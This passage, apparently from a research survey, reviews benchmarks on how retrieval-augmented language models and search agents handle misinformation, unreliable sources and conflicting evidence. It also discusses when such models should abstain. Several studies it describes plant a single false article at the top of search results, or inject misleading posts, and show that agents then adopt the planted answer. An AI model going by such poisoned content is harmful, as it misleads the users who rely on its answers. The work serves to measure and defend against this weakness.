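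The table shows the percentage of claims that each of eight models judged correctly with no posts, with the top one or top five posts from a search of the whole collection, and with posts labelled misleading. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | No posts | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
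| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

Every model did worse with retrieved posts than with none, even though the prompt warned that the posts could be unrelated or wrong. On average, models lost 3.4 points with one post and 4.6 points with five. Misleading posts alone cut the average score from 65.0% to 36.5%.

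The last column overstates the danger. The researchers chose those posts because they had led a language model to a wrong verdict, so low scores are partly a result of the selection. Zeng and colleagues checked whether the labels were peculiar to GPT-4 by having two other models relabel some of the posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.65 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. So the posts mislead several models, but this doesn't show that a careful person would call them misleading.

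Zeng and colleagues also report that the search returned at least one misleading post for 21.3% of claims when it retrieved one post and 44.8% when it retrieved five. Only 29.8% of the claims have a misleading post of their own, so the rate for five posts must include posts that misled GPT-4 about a different claim, unless the researchers left some claims out of the calculation. Five posts drawn at random from the collection would include at least one labelled misleading about 44% of the time. The rate for a single post is about twice what a random draw would give, so it is better evidence that search tends to return such posts.

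The researchers also tested Corrective RAG (CRAG), which uses a separate trained model to rate each passage's relevance and searches the web when the ratings are low. Llama 2 scored 50.6% with no posts and 37.2% with CRAG and the posts collected for each claim. A relevance rating can't catch a slanted post that is on topic, and the web search, which CRAG used for 70.1% of the claims, often added text of little use. However, the comparison doesn't include Llama 2 with the same posts but without CRAG, so CRAG may have reduced the damage without undoing it.

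Four people judged a sample of 64 claims with and without the posts. Two had research training in related fields and did about equally well both ways, while the two with only basic knowledge of politics did better with the posts. The models did worse with the posts on the same sample. Four people are too few to measure the gap between people and models, but the result shows that the posts contain information a reader could use.

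### Natural and machine-made falsehoods on the same health questions

The health study by Amirshahi and Bigdeli comes closest to a direct comparison, because it has natural and machine-made false documents for the same questions. The questions come from a 2020 and a 2021 competition on health misinformation, one covering Covid-19 treatments and the other general medicine, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had rated web pages for correctness, credibility and usefulness. The researchers kept the 49 questions that had at least one clearly helpful page and one clearly harmful page, leaving 422 helpful and 296 harmful pages.

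They added six kinds of machine-made false document from earlier work:

- Rewriter documents restate a harmful page in a different style.
- Paraphraser documents rephrase a harmful page more closely.
- Fact-inversion documents take a helpful page and flip its claims, which makes them synthetic edits.
- Two kinds of few-shot document imitate harmful examples, either from the same question or from other questions.
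- Liar documents are written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer.

Six models answered each question, given one document at a time. Another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the medical consensus. The table shows the share of answers that agreed for three of the models on the 27 general medical questions, when these were phrased neutrally.

| Model | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page |
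|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 97.4 | 36.0 |

A single real harmful web page made most answers wrong, though GPT-4.1 could answer 24 of the 27 questions correctly on its own. Liar documents, which contain invented falsehoods, did more damage than this natural misinformation and produced the lowest scores for all three models. In DRUID, synthetic passages distorted the models' behaviour in a different way, and trained models did far better on CounterFact than on real text. No simple correction, such as subtracting a few points from every synthetic score, could account for all these differences.

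The intervals around these percentages are too narrow. For GPT-4.1 on harmful pages, the interval is 30.9% to 45.1%, about what 175 independent answers would give. But the answers are not independent, because the 175 pages cover only 27 questions. A model that is confident in its answer to a question will tend to resist every harmful page on that question.

The user's phrasing also affects the answer. When a question assumed the wrong answer, for example by starting with "My doctor told me", GPT-4.1 without documents agreed with the consensus 66.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% when the question leaned towards the right answer. Synthetic tests usually ask plain questions, so they don't measure this effect.

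Further tests with GPT-4.1 showed that answers can stay accurate when helpful evidence is also present. The researchers supplied helpful and false documents together, in both orders and in pools where one kind outnumbered the other eight to two. They also found that the models resisted misinformation about Covid-19 better than other health misinformation, and they suggest safety training as a possible reason. Another possible reason is that the models learned the corrections, because journalists and health agencies debunked the Covid-19 claims so often.

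### Invented webs

Researchers can't control what is on the real web or which page a search engine ranks first. Two groups have therefore each built a small artificial web, in which they know every fact and can add a single falsehood.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, had GPT-5 generate four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, some of them unreliable by design. They wrote questions about each world and removed any that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, leaving 587. Each model could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In half of the runs, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the results for the first search. In their worked example, four articles give the maximum fine under an invented law as $2.5 million. The false one cites a made-up study and says the real figure is $8.7 million and that $2.5 million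 is a common mistake.

With a false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7% and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. The models hardly searched more, and they remained confident in their wrong answers. GPT-5 made 6.61 tool calls per question, compared with 6.45 without the article. On 50 questions from one of the worlds, people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. This shows that the questions are solvable, but the sample is small and each person answered the same question in both conditions.

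The experiment has no run with a true article in the top position or the false one lower down, so it can't separate the effect of the article's falsehood from the effect of its rank. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat the first result as the best evidence, but they leave testing this to later work.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests agents on tasks where the correct answer is harder to find than a false one. Each of its 100 hand-written tasks has a correct answer that no document states. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent has to combine a supplier list, certificate dates and delivery records, and a separate set of records leads to the same answer. The test also adds one short trade article that names a different supplier.

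Four models solved between 82% and 96% of the tasks without the article. With it, the success rate fell from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4, from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and to 1% for MiMo v2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models now gave the planted answer on between 73% and 98% of the tasks they had solved before. GPT-5.4 also made fewer searches, 4.5 per task instead of 7.1.

Further runs with GPT-5.4 show where it goes wrong. All of them include the false article.

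| What GPT-5.4 received | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The ordinary search tool | 12 |
| The same, with a general instruction to verify evidence | 28 |
| The same, with guidance to check summaries against records (two versions) | 67 and 64 |
| The search tool, with one true report that states the answer | 63 |
| All the relevant records at once, with no search | 91 |

When GPT-5.4 had all the evidence, it resisted the false article in nine out of ten cases. Its main failure was stopping the search too early. The study describes this with a simple model. Suppose an agent needs *m* more steps to find the records that refute a false answer, and at each step has probability *s* of giving up and accepting what it has. It then returns the false answer with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*. If *s* is 0.2 and *m* is 5, that is about 67%, even for an agent that always answers correctly once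 it has the records.

A reader trained on fixed sets of passages learns to choose between pieces of evidence it already has, so the training may not make it any better at continuing to search. *EchoSpec*, however, rewarded its agents for searching until they found the original evidence, and it would be worth testing that training in one of these invented webs.

Both invented webs differ from natural misinformation in ways that could help or hurt a model. In the synthetic web, true facts appear in several articles and the planted falsehood in only one, so a model can find the truth by counting sources. On the real web, people copy popular falsehoods from each other. In *DRNOISE*, only the false article states an answer directly, whereas on the real web a fact-check may state the correct answer just as plainly. Shah and Ozgur describe their worlds as a complement to tests on the real web, and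 GPT-5's score of 18.2% is not an estimate of how often it is wrong there.

### What makes natural tests difficult

Tests on real web misinformation depend on people to judge what is false. RAGuard relies on PolitiFact, and the health study relies on assessors who compared pages with the medical consensus. PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire", and RAGuard drops the intermediate ratings because a post can hardly mislead a model about a claim that is half true. This makes scoring easier but removes many of the claims on which slanted evidence has an effect. People also disagree about what a passage says. In DRUID, agreement between the two annotators was 0.71 overall on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.50 for the claims from Northern Ireland. Some of a model's apparent errors on such passages may therefore reflect doubtful labels.

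Selective framing causes a different problem, because the passage may contain no false sentence. In one RAGuard example, a true claim refers to 2010 while the post refers to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Both can be accurate, but models took the post as a contradiction. A detector trained to find altered text, like the one Hong and colleagues trained for MacNoise, would have no altered text to detect. False-answer adoption is also harder to define when no one has planted an answer. For a true-or-false claim, the false answer is the opposite verdict, which a model may reach by guessing. Evaluators can count an error as adoption only if the model gives the right verdict in several attempts without the passage and the wrong one with it.

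A model may also have read RAGuard's fact-checks during training, since PolitiFact publishes its verdicts and some of the claims are more than 20 years old. The models score 57% to 75% without any posts, which suggests that they remember only some of the verdicts. Training a model to rely on its memory would raise its score on the claims it remembers without making it better at judging Reddit posts. In DRUID, the verdict may instead be in the evidence, because the passages include pages published after the claim, some of them by fact-checkers.

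Shah and Ozgur's filter for memorized answers won't work well on true-or-false claims. A model that guesses at random is right at least twice in four attempts 69% of the time, so the filter would throw out most of the claims the model doesn't know. Using only claims that first appeared after the model's training ended is safer, but fact-checkers publish a limited number of them, and the test goes out of date with each new model.

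### A paired test

The most direct way to find out whether results on synthetic edits predict behaviour on natural misinformation is to test both on the same questions. Researchers would choose questions to which people have published a wrong answer, and give the model the same true passages each time plus one false passage. The false passage would be either a real one from the web or a true passage edited to give the same wrong answer. The wrong answer must be the same in both cases because a widely held false belief is usually more plausible than a randomly chosen name, and may have appeared in the model's training data. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from the kind of error rather than the kind of text.

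Two intermediate versions would help explain any difference. One is a machine-written article that argues for the wrong answer, and the other is a language model's paraphrase of the real page. The paraphrase keeps the page's argument but removes its spelling mistakes, layout and tone. The reader model would train on edited passages from other questions. The figures below are invented and show accuracy in per cent.

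| False passage | Before training | After training | Gain | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited copy of a true passage | 40 | 60 | 20 | – |
| Machine-written article | 38 | 52 | 14 | 0.70 |
| Paraphrase of the real page | 42 | 48 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Real page | 42 | 47 | 5 | 0.25 |

Training helps this reader with machine-written falsehoods but does little for those that people publish. The gain is almost as small on the paraphrase as on the real page, so the reader's difficulty is with the way the page's argument is made, not with untidy web prose. If the gain on the paraphrase had been 14 points, the style of web text would be the likelier cause, and training on more varied prose might be enough.

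The health collection already has most of these versions, including harmful pages, their paraphrases, inverted helpful pages and invented articles, so a group with a trained reader could run the comparison without writing new documents. But the collection has only 49 questions, so a gain of ten points is five questions. If training corrected the answers to eight questions and made three others wrong, the split would not be strong evidence of an effect. By the paired test that Chen and colleagues used, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time if training had no effect. Adding more documents per question doesn't solve this, because documents for the same question share an answer.

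In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built part of their test set from real scientific claims with evidence from research abstracts, and had GPT-5 write conflicting evidence in the same style. On the set's 1,004 misinformation questions, GPT-5 was the most accurate of seven released models, at 61.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.6%. GPT-5 may have had an advantage on text it wrote. To test models on real misinformation, researchers would still have to find a published falsehood for each claim.

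RAGuard could supply the other half on a larger scale, since it has 788 claims with at least one misleading post. People would first have to check the posts and record what makes each one misleading, because GPT-4's mistakes are not a sound basis for a test of judgement. They could then edit a passage for each claim so that it leads to the same wrong verdict, and use the claims PolitiFact checked most recently to limit how much a model can rely on memory.

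## Is the reader judging the source, or only the claim?

Even if a gain carries over to real web pages, it may have nothing to do with where the pages came from. If an anonymous blog gives Shymkent as the capital of Kazakhstan and the reader still answers Astana, it may have discounted the blog, or it may have used the memory shortcut, recalling the capital and ignoring the source. A researcher can test this by putting the same false sentence on a government website, or a true sentence on the blog. A reader that uses only its memory will give the same answer whatever the source.

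Whether the reader judges the source or only the claim matters most on questions it can't answer from memory. If two passages give different sales figures for the same company, both figures may look plausible, and the only reason to prefer one may be that it comes from the company's audited accounts. RAGuard can't measure the ability to choose between passages by their source because all its posts come from Reddit.

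### Learn2Discern

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces Learn2Discern, a benchmark that measures source discernment and truth discernment separately. A model shows source discernment when it changes its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. It shows truth discernment when it changes its answer more for a claim that brings the answer closer to the truth than for one that doesn't.

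Every question has a numerical answer, such as the share of Americans who held some opinion in 1973. The model first answers from memory. The researchers then tell it that a named news site reported a certain figure and ask it to answer again. That figure is the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3, so about one claim in five is true.

The 132 news sites are real. Their reliability scores combine ratings from several organizations, and their popularity scores depend on links from other websites. The researchers picked 22 sites for each combination of three popularity levels and two reliability levels, so a site's popularity barely predicts its reliability. They paired sites with claims without regard to truth, so a reliable site is as likely as an unreliable one to give a false figure.

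Let *P₁* be the model's first answer, *P₂* its second answer, *C* the claimed figure, *T* the true one and *R* the site's reliability. Then:

update: Δ = |*P₁* − *P₂*|

improvement: *I* = |*P₁* − *T*| − |*C* − *T*|

source discernment = ρ(Δ, *R*)

truth discernment = ρ(Δ, *I*)

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Suppose a model first says that Africa has 50 countries. The true number is 54, so the model's error is 4. A claim of 53 is off by 1 and has an improvement of 4 − 1 = 3, while a claim of 40 is off by 14 and has an improvement of 4 − 14 = −10. A model with good truth discernment moves further toward the claim of 53. If that claim came from a fringe site and the claim of 40 from a respected newspaper, a model with good source discernment would move further toward the claim of 40.

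Another measure, correct defence, is the share of initially correct answers the model keeps when it sees a false claim. The researchers also surveyed 299 American chatbot users, and large majorities agreed that chatbots should behave in all three ways.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested 13 models in about 670,000 trials. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
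|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.060 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.043 | −0.07 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 0.53 |

Source discernment was close to zero for every model, between 0.019 and 0.06. When two sites made the same claim about the same question, the models shifted further toward the claim when it came from the more reliable site only 51% to 52% of the time. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, but both correlations were small (0.07 and 0.03). The researchers suspect that models learn to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

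Truth discernment was also low, but it rose by 0.12 to 0.16 in all four comparisons of an older model with its successor. Larger models also did better than smaller ones in three of four comparisons, the exception being Qwen2.5. Source discernment showed no such trend. It rose from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, then fell in GPT-5. Two of the larger models had higher source discernment than their smaller versions, but by less than 0.03.

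GPT-5's results are what one would expect from a model that relies on its memory, because relying on memory raises both truth discernment and correct defence without the model judging the source. If a test reported only those two measures, GPT-5 would look much more sceptical of bad sources than GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the two hardly differ in that respect.

#### Misjudging a source and ignoring the judgement

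A model could score near zero because it misjudges which sites are reliable, or because it judges them well but doesn't use that judgement. To tell these failures apart, the researchers used a prompt that told the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 and then update accordingly. The ratings correlated with the official scores at 0.41, so the models know something about the sites but often misjudge them.

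With this prompt, source discernment was 0.089 when measured against the official scores and 0.46 when measured against the models' own ratings. The models therefore act on their own ratings to some extent, though far from perfectly. But they rated each site after seeing its claim, and may have marked some sites down because the claimed figure looked wrong. Part of the 0.46 could therefore reflect judgement of the claim, which the measure is meant to exclude. Asking for the rating before showing the claim would prevent this.

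A prompt that described the task as weighing new evidence against a prior belief also raised source discernment, but it made the models update too much and abandon correct answers more often.

#### How far to trust the near-zero scores

Learn2Discern's main measure probably understates how well models judge sources. Updates are larger on questions whose answers are in the thousands than on questions about percentages, whatever the source, and this weakens any correlation between update size and source reliability. The comparison of matched pairs avoids that problem, but a model that rightly keeps a correct answer moves by zero for both sites, which counts as a tie and pulls the score towards 50%. The score could therefore understate source discernment in models that remember many answers, such as GPT-5. Counting only the questions that a model first got wrong would remove this effect.

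Neither problem undermines the comparison between popularity and reliability, because both correlations come from the same trials. The figure of 0.46 also shows that the measure can detect a fairly strong relation.

The models may also have treated the claims as hearsay, since a user was reporting what a site had said. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore tried two other wordings on GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, which presented the site's claim as something the model had found in its own web search. Source discernment stayed between 0.002 and 0.037. Each test had 2,000 trials, enough to rule out a large improvement but not a rise from 0.03 to 0.06.

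The benchmark covers only questions with numeric answers, and the model sees one sentence attributed to a site, not a retrieved page. The researchers trained none of the models, so the results describe how a reader behaves before any training to discount unreliable sources. The researchers also released about 280,000 further questions that others could use for such training.

### Sources when memory can't help

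*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) uses documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters so that models can't answer from memory. GPT-4o wrote the documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to Reddit, fan fiction and unsigned conspiracy tracts. Each document has a web address or is marked as being of unknown origin, and appears among irrelevant web pages. The prompt tells the model being tested to ignore untrustworthy sources.

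The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contains the answer, and the model should decline to give it. In the second, a reliable document (the Britannica entry) and an unreliable one give slightly different figures. The third asks for a factual summary based on both kinds of document, and the Britannica entry is again the reliable one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of four models used the unreliable document, which was fan fiction. In the second task, answering "I don't know" also counts as an error.

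| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction alone | 99.8 | 71.3 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Fan fiction contradicts Britannica | 24.3 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Summary from both | 29.5 | 6.7 | 33.5 | 48.7 |

o3 almost always chose Britannica when the two documents disagreed, but it repeated the story's figure almost every time when the story was the only document with an answer. It evidently treats Britannica as the better source, but only when it has to choose between them. All the tested models could say which sources were better when asked directly. A test that only uses contradicting documents would miss the larger failure, which is repeating a poor source's claim when no other document has an answer.

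These results don't show whether the models used the web address or the writing style, since the fan fiction also reads like a story. A second version of the contradiction task suggests that style helped. Ahdritz and Kleiman took 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a conflicting detail into each pair, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. In this version, both articles read like news. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents to 28.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%. Many of Gemini's errors were refusals to answer. In one, it wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but still answered that it didn't know.

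Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed differences of style altogether. They presented the facts as plain tables about invented people, buildings and events, and attributed each table to an invented newspaper, government agency, social media user or private person. The two conflicting facts were equally plausible. The model had to choose between answers A and B, and the researchers measured the effect of the source as

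source preference = *P*(A | tables with sources) − *P*(A | tables without sources)

If a model gives A a probability of 52% without sources and 67% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts, showing each pair in both orders.

The 13 open-weight models ranked sources fairly similarly, with government agencies first, newspapers second, and private persons and social media users last. Every model also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. This matches the influence of popularity in Learn2Discern, although here the input included the numbers, so the models didn't have to recall them.

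These preferences did not hold when the less credible source's table appeared twice. When two social media users each posted the same table, the preference shifted towards them by an average of 33.9 points, enough for every model to favour them over the government agency. Repeating one user's table shifted it by 30.0 points, while naming both users above a single table shifted it by only 6.2. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text, not to the number of people who agreed. The echoes in *EchoSpec* exploit the same weakness.

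Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B to resist repetition. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to testing a trained skill on unfamiliar sources. The training used only newspapers and private persons as sources. The trained copy learned to match the answers the original model gave before any table was repeated, even when a table appeared twice. The test used new facts and two new source types, government agencies and social media users. Together with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition between these two source types from 33.2 points to 7.2, averaged over seven runs.

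Resistance to repetition carried over to new types of source. But the training didn't teach the model which sources are better, because it trained the model to match the original model's preferences. The main comparison covers only source types not seen in training, so it can't show how much of the gain on the trained types was retained.

### Separating the source's effect from the claim's

A model that responds to sources may still respond in the wrong direction. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added a hint to multiple-choice questions saying that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought the answer was, say, C. They measured the change in the log-odds of that answer, log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability that the model picks it. In three small reasoning models, the change was roughly the sum of two terms:

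change in log-odds ≈ α(source) + η(question, suggested answer)

The first term depends only on who gave the hint, and the second on how easily the model is swayed towards that answer to that question. Professors had more influence than friends, who had about as much as dogs. The influence of a friend's hint on a given question predicted the influence of a dog's hint well, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. Much of the model's response therefore depended on the claim, and little on the source.

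In this set-up, we can also calculate how far a hint should move the reader. Suppose a source is right with probability *r* on a four-option question, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. Its hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by log[3*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)], which is zero when *r* is 25% and negative below that. But when Guo and colleagues told Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B that a source was right 25% of the time, or never, both models moved towards its suggestion. They did move away from an answer when a hint said outright that it was wrong. Larger models may do better, but the test is easy to repeat on any reader.

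### When a weak source looks rigorous

Models may also judge a source by how professional it sounds. *Whose Facts Win?* and Learn2Discern show a model little more than the source's name, but a real page also has a way of presenting evidence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) varied this presentation in more than a million trials with six models. Each trial is a workplace message thread in which four sources estimate a quantity such as customer retention. An analyst's estimate may conflict with the others, and the model has to settle on a number.

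The analyst's message comes in six versions. One only states the claim. Three describe a sound method, one with valid statistics, one with impossible statistics, and one with none. Two use technical jargon that doesn't suit the problem, one with statistics and one without. One example of an impossible statistic is a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03% based on 2,400 customers. A sample of that size would give an interval nearly 60 times as wide.

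The analyst's influence is

source preference index = (*ŷ* − *c*) ÷ (*a* − *c*)

where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* the analyst's and *c* the average of the others. An index of 0 means that the model followed the other sources, and 1 that it followed the analyst. In one trial the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst said 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked in its reasoning that the analyst's interval was suspiciously narrow, then planned to answer 52% to 55%, an index between 0.82 and 0.91.

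When nobody else supported the analyst, describing a sound method moved the models most of the way towards the analyst's estimate. Adding valid statistics moved them further, and adding impossible statistics instead had about 74% of that extra effect. Unsuitable jargon had hardly any effect, so the models can tell some bad methods from good ones. All six models spotted the impossible interval in at least 95% of cases when they reviewed the analyst's claim alone. They did much worse on the impossible marketing statistic, which takes specialist knowledge to catch, so on that topic they were swayed at least partly because they couldn't recognise the error.

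Pradhan and Goley also tried prompts, including a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make. They conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because models that lost trust in the impossible statistics also lost trust in valid ones, but their figures are more encouraging. The table gives the index for an analyst nobody supports.

| Model | Impossible, no checklist | Valid, no checklist | Impossible, checklist | Valid, checklist |
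|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

With the checklist, the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. For GPT-5.4 it grew from 0.10 to 0.28, and its trust in valid statistics barely fell. In two of the models, though, trust in the impossible statistics rose. Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that a user can't write such a checklist without knowing in advance what is wrong. Still, the result suggests that models have some ability to check a source's numbers, which training could develop.

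If the unreliable passages in training are crude and the reliable ones contain methods and statistics, the reader can learn a new shortcut and trust anything that sounds like a report. A fabricated study would then easily fool it.

### Holding out the sources

In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to give a web text a reliability score from 0.1 to 1. The model scores one text at a time and doesn't answer questions. They used a source-disjoint split, assigning 80% of the sources, with all their articles, to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing, so the model couldn't score a test article by recognizing its site.

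Testing on articles from new sites doesn't remove every shortcut. To get enough unreliable text, Chandra and colleagues damaged reliable articles in eight ways, for example by shuffling words, changing numbers or swapping words for their opposites. Each label is the site's rating multiplied by a factor for the kind of damage, such as 0.4 for opposites. The test articles have the same kinds of damage, so a model could predict much of the score by recognizing shuffled words. Its accuracy would then be weak evidence of how it would judge a well-written article from a dishonest site.

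A good result on a held-out newspaper may also reflect what the language model learned before it was trained to discount sources, since it has probably already read about well-known newspapers. As with facts, a test needs some sources that are invented or newer than the model, and passages that give grounds for judging them. For example, a passage might show that a site had to correct two of the three figures it published earlier.

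### A test for a trained reader

The test should use sources the reader didn't see in training and vary their reliability independently of whether their claims are true. This gives four kinds of passage, with true and false claims from both reliable and unreliable sources. The score for each kind is the share of questions on which the reader adopts the passage's claim. The percentages below are invented, and assume questions that the reader can't answer from memory but for which other passages give some evidence.

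| Reader | Reliable source, true claim | Reliable source, false claim | Unreliable source, true claim | Unreliable source, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80 | 70 | 78 | 68 |
| Learned to judge claims | 80 | 40 | 78 | 38 |
| Learned to judge sources | 82 | 72 | 45 | 35 |
| Learned both | 85 | 45 | 55 | 15 |
| Learned to distrust everything | 45 | 35 | 43 | 33 |

The source effect is the average of the first two columns minus the average of the last two. The truth effect is the average of the two true columns minus the average of the two false ones. The untrained reader has a source effect of 2 points and a truth effect of 10. Learning to judge claims raises only the truth effect, to 40, and learning to judge sources raises only the source effect, to 37.

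Most ordinary tests include only the first and last columns, true claims from good sources and false claims from bad ones. On those columns, the reader that judges claims scores 80 and 38 and the one that judges sources scores 82 and 35, so these tests can't distinguish them. Of the single-skill readers, the one that distrusts everything does best on false claims, and its problem shows up only on true claims.

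In training data, reliable sources should be right more often than unreliable ones. If reliability were independent of truth there, as it is in the test data, a reader rewarded for right answers would learn that sources don't matter. But reliable sources should sometimes be wrong, or the reader could learn to follow them blindly.

Learn2Discern could supply much of the material. Researchers could train on 11 of the 22 sites in each of its six groups and test on the other 11, which would keep popularity and reliability separate in both the training and test sets. To test whether site names or prose cause the result, they would show the same passage under different site names and different passages under the same name. The retained gain would be the increase in the source effect on unseen sites divided by the increase on the training sites.

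The number of sites limits the precision of such a test more than the number of questions does. With 66 unseen sites, the correlation between a site's reliability and its average influence would have a margin of error of about 0.24 if the true value were zero, however many questions the reader answered about each site. A test of this size could therefore miss a modest skill at judging new sources. Adding invented sources is easy, but their reliability exists only in the evidence researchers write into the passages, so results on them should be reported separately from results on real sites.

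## Does the reader abstain at the right times when the evidence conflicts?

A reader should abstain when it has no good reason to prefer one source or claim over another. Training it to discount unreliable passages could make it worse at this. The reader may learn to pick a side even when the evidence is evenly split. It may also become so distrustful of passages that it abstains when it could have found the correct answer.

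### When abstaining is right

Passages can fail to give a single clear answer for several reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Situation | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| One passage is false and the truth can be found | Two reports name Astana as the capital and a doctored entry names Shymkent | Give the true answer |
| The evidence is balanced | Two equally credible reports give different sales figures for a company | Report both figures and the disagreement, without choosing |
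| The question has several right answers | "When was Michael Jordan born?", with pages on the basketball player (1963) and a professor (1956) | Give each date with the person it belongs to |
| The retriever found nothing relevant | A question about a capital city, with passages on wheat exports | Answer from memory if possible, otherwise abstain |

Researchers disagree about the last row, specifically whether a reader should answer from memory when no passage supports the answer. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) trains a reader to reply "I don't know" only when neither its memory nor the passages contain the answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) counts any answer that no passage supports as an error, even if it is correct. Setiawan's rule suits a system that may answer only from a company's own documents, but a general assistant that followed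 it would withhold answers it knows. The same reader can score well under one rule and badly under the other, so researchers have to state which rule a test uses.

The Michael Jordan example comes from RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions that mixes ambiguity with misinformation, introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025). Each question has one to three valid answers, and one to three documents support each answer. The researchers added to each question up to two documents with the right answer replaced by a wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. A question has 5.53 documents on average, of which 3.84 support a valid answer.

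In the example, a third document gives 1998 as the basketball player's birth year. A reader should keep 1956 and reject 1998, although each date appears in only one document. To do so, it has to work out whom each document describes. The 1956 document is about a different person, so it contradicts nothing, while the 1998 document contradicts another account of the same person. A reader that has learned to discount whatever the majority doesn't support would drop both dates. RAMDocs makes this mistake likely because the number of documents supporting a valid answer varies, and a false answer can have as many as a true one.

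The best existing method that Wang and colleagues tested on RAMDocs, using Llama 3.3 70B, reached an exact-match score of only 32.6%. Every RAMDocs question has a valid answer supported by a document, so the test can measure needless abstention but not whether a reader abstains when it should. The same researchers introduced MADAM-RAG, the debating method that abstained so often in the *EchoSpec* tests. In their own tests, it beat other methods by up to 11.4 points on ambiguous questions and 15.8 points on misinformation, so good results on one set of conflicts did not prevent heavy abstention on another.

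### Measuring abstention

A reader that can abstain needs a confidence score for each answer, such as the probability it gives to that answer. The reader abstains when the score falls below a threshold the developer sets. Coverage is the share of questions the reader answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right, and risk is the share that are wrong.

The table shows five invented answers in order of confidence. Each row gives the results if the system answers that question and all those above it.

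| Confidence | Right? | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.80 | No | 60% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.65 | Yes | 80% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.60 | No | 100% | 60% | 40% |

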